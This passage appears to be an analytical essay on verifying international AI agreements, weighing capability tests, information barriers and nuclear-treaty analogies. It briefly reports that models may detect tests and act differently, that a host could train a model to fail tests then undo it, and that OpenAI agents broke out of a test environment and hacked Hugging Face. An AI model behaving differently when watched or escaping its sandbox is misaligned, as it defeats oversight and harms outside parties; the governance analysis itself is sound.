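Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what the parties care about. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, for example on help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The companies also committed to testing whether their models were approaching those thresholds.

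A pass shows only that the testers did not get the model to do the dangerous thing, not that it cannot. Plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not anybody is measuring it, but a model may detect signs of a test and respond differently, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. A host could also train the model to fail on questions that resemble the test, then undo that training before using the model. Commitments would reveal this change to the model file only if inspectors also checked the model in use.

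Tests also quickly become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks models can complete with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, adding tasks four times as long as current models can manage would keep a test useful for only about seven more months.

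Even an inspector who sees the secret evidence may not reach a clear verdict. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In effect, people acted as the information barrier. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. An automated barrier would keep the same evidence secret but leave it just as ambiguous.

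### Showing that a forbidden use is absent

The wording of a ban on using AI to design weapons could last for decades because it names the harm directly, but violations would be hard to recognise. An object with no plutonium gives a neutron reading close to the natural background, whereas harmless conversations have no such baseline. A user can split a weapons question into several ordinary chemistry questions, and the same answer may help a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. The software that looks for violations could need constant updates.

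Rules written in advance can also miss an obvious incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not consider the break-in serious enough to meet the reporting threshold in that law, SB 53.

California has since considered broader rules. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent testing at every stage of development and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A company could evade a literal version of that definition by having an engineer approve each step without reading it, so inspectors would need to know how much the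 human contributed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to estimate how much of the company's research is done by AI, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to check such figures. That is far more access than an information barrier gives inspectors, who see only a green light.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

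*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) gives the most optimistic reading of nuclear history. Baker, later the first author of the six-layer verification plan, examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of treaty, the strongest verification system had no known major failure. Baker argues that preparation could make the problems of verifying large-scale AI training about as manageable as those of verifying nuclear treaties. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly.

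But those nuclear successes are a poor guide to the hardest part of the AI problem. Inspectors counted missiles, accounted for declared nuclear material and monitored for nuclear explosions, without having to judge a secret property of a warhead. Information barriers were meant to make such judgments possible, but they never entered routine use. One of Baker's example rules would stop a training run when the model's hacking ability reached a set level on "some objective benchmark", which assumes that a suitable attribute exists.

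Baker's claim is conditional, though, and covers only training on thousands of specialised chips. Baker also wants computation thresholds to fall as algorithms improve. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, which supports starting with an incomplete system. But that approach is risky, since Iraq came close to building a bomb under the early inspections.

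Cankaya thinks aggregate measures, such as total computation, are too coarse, and would instead check individual computations inside the sealed auditing environment. This addresses the problem that a data centre can do permitted and forbidden work with the same number of operations. But finer checks bring the inspector's equipment closer to the host's secrets. Cankaya's sampling and sealed verdicts reduce that risk, but someone still has to define what makes a computation forbidden, which is hardest where an AI auditor must interpret the content.

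Daley is wary of demands for ever closer inspection. When hosts fear spying, they restrict access, which leaves inspectors less certain. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which makes the hosts more fearful. Better analysis can worsen the problem, because the software that finds a violation can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its figure on how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology.

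An information barrier might break this loop by limiting what the inspector receives, but Daley doubts that it would be enough against a state. A series of simple reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly when combined with satellite images and hiring records. Daley therefore wants designers to measure what each method leaks under repeated questions and to let the host check what the inspector has collected and kept.

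Daley also requires less of the attribute than Baker or Cankaya do. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a threshold, but could continue to build more capable models. They would treat training computation as a warning sign, "not capability itself". Kaplan's figures are a problem even for this plan, because the parties would get no warning of a dangerous model trained below the threshold. Daley accepts that the parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changed, and proposes joint tests in short cycles. Scientists spent two decades developing methods for the nuclear test ban treaty, a pace far too slow for AI.

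Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw lessons from a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The researchers propose a new international body that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when it found something unusual. Inspections would start automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse an ally of a great power.

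But "unusual" is another attribute that somebody has to define, and a new product or a broken cooling system could look as strange as a secret training run. A mistake would matter less here, since a trigger would lead only to an inspection. The inspectors would need the expertise to recognise what they found. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the triggers and the inspectors' training would need frequent revision.

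*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions rather than looking for one decisive measurement. It discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary company reports as medium, and that of compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre as low, since no international body has the power to demand such lists.

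The easiest tools reveal the least about a secret computation. A database of news and research papers would not show what a cluster is running, and even a complete list of chips would not show whether their owner was using them to train a forbidden model. Krawec responds that the IAEA does not rely on any one source. It compares what states declare with what inspectors measure and what others publish, so a false declaration has to match the other sources to go undetected. If an AI inspectorate worked the same way, a barrier's result would be one piece of evidence among several, and an imperfect attribute could still be useful.
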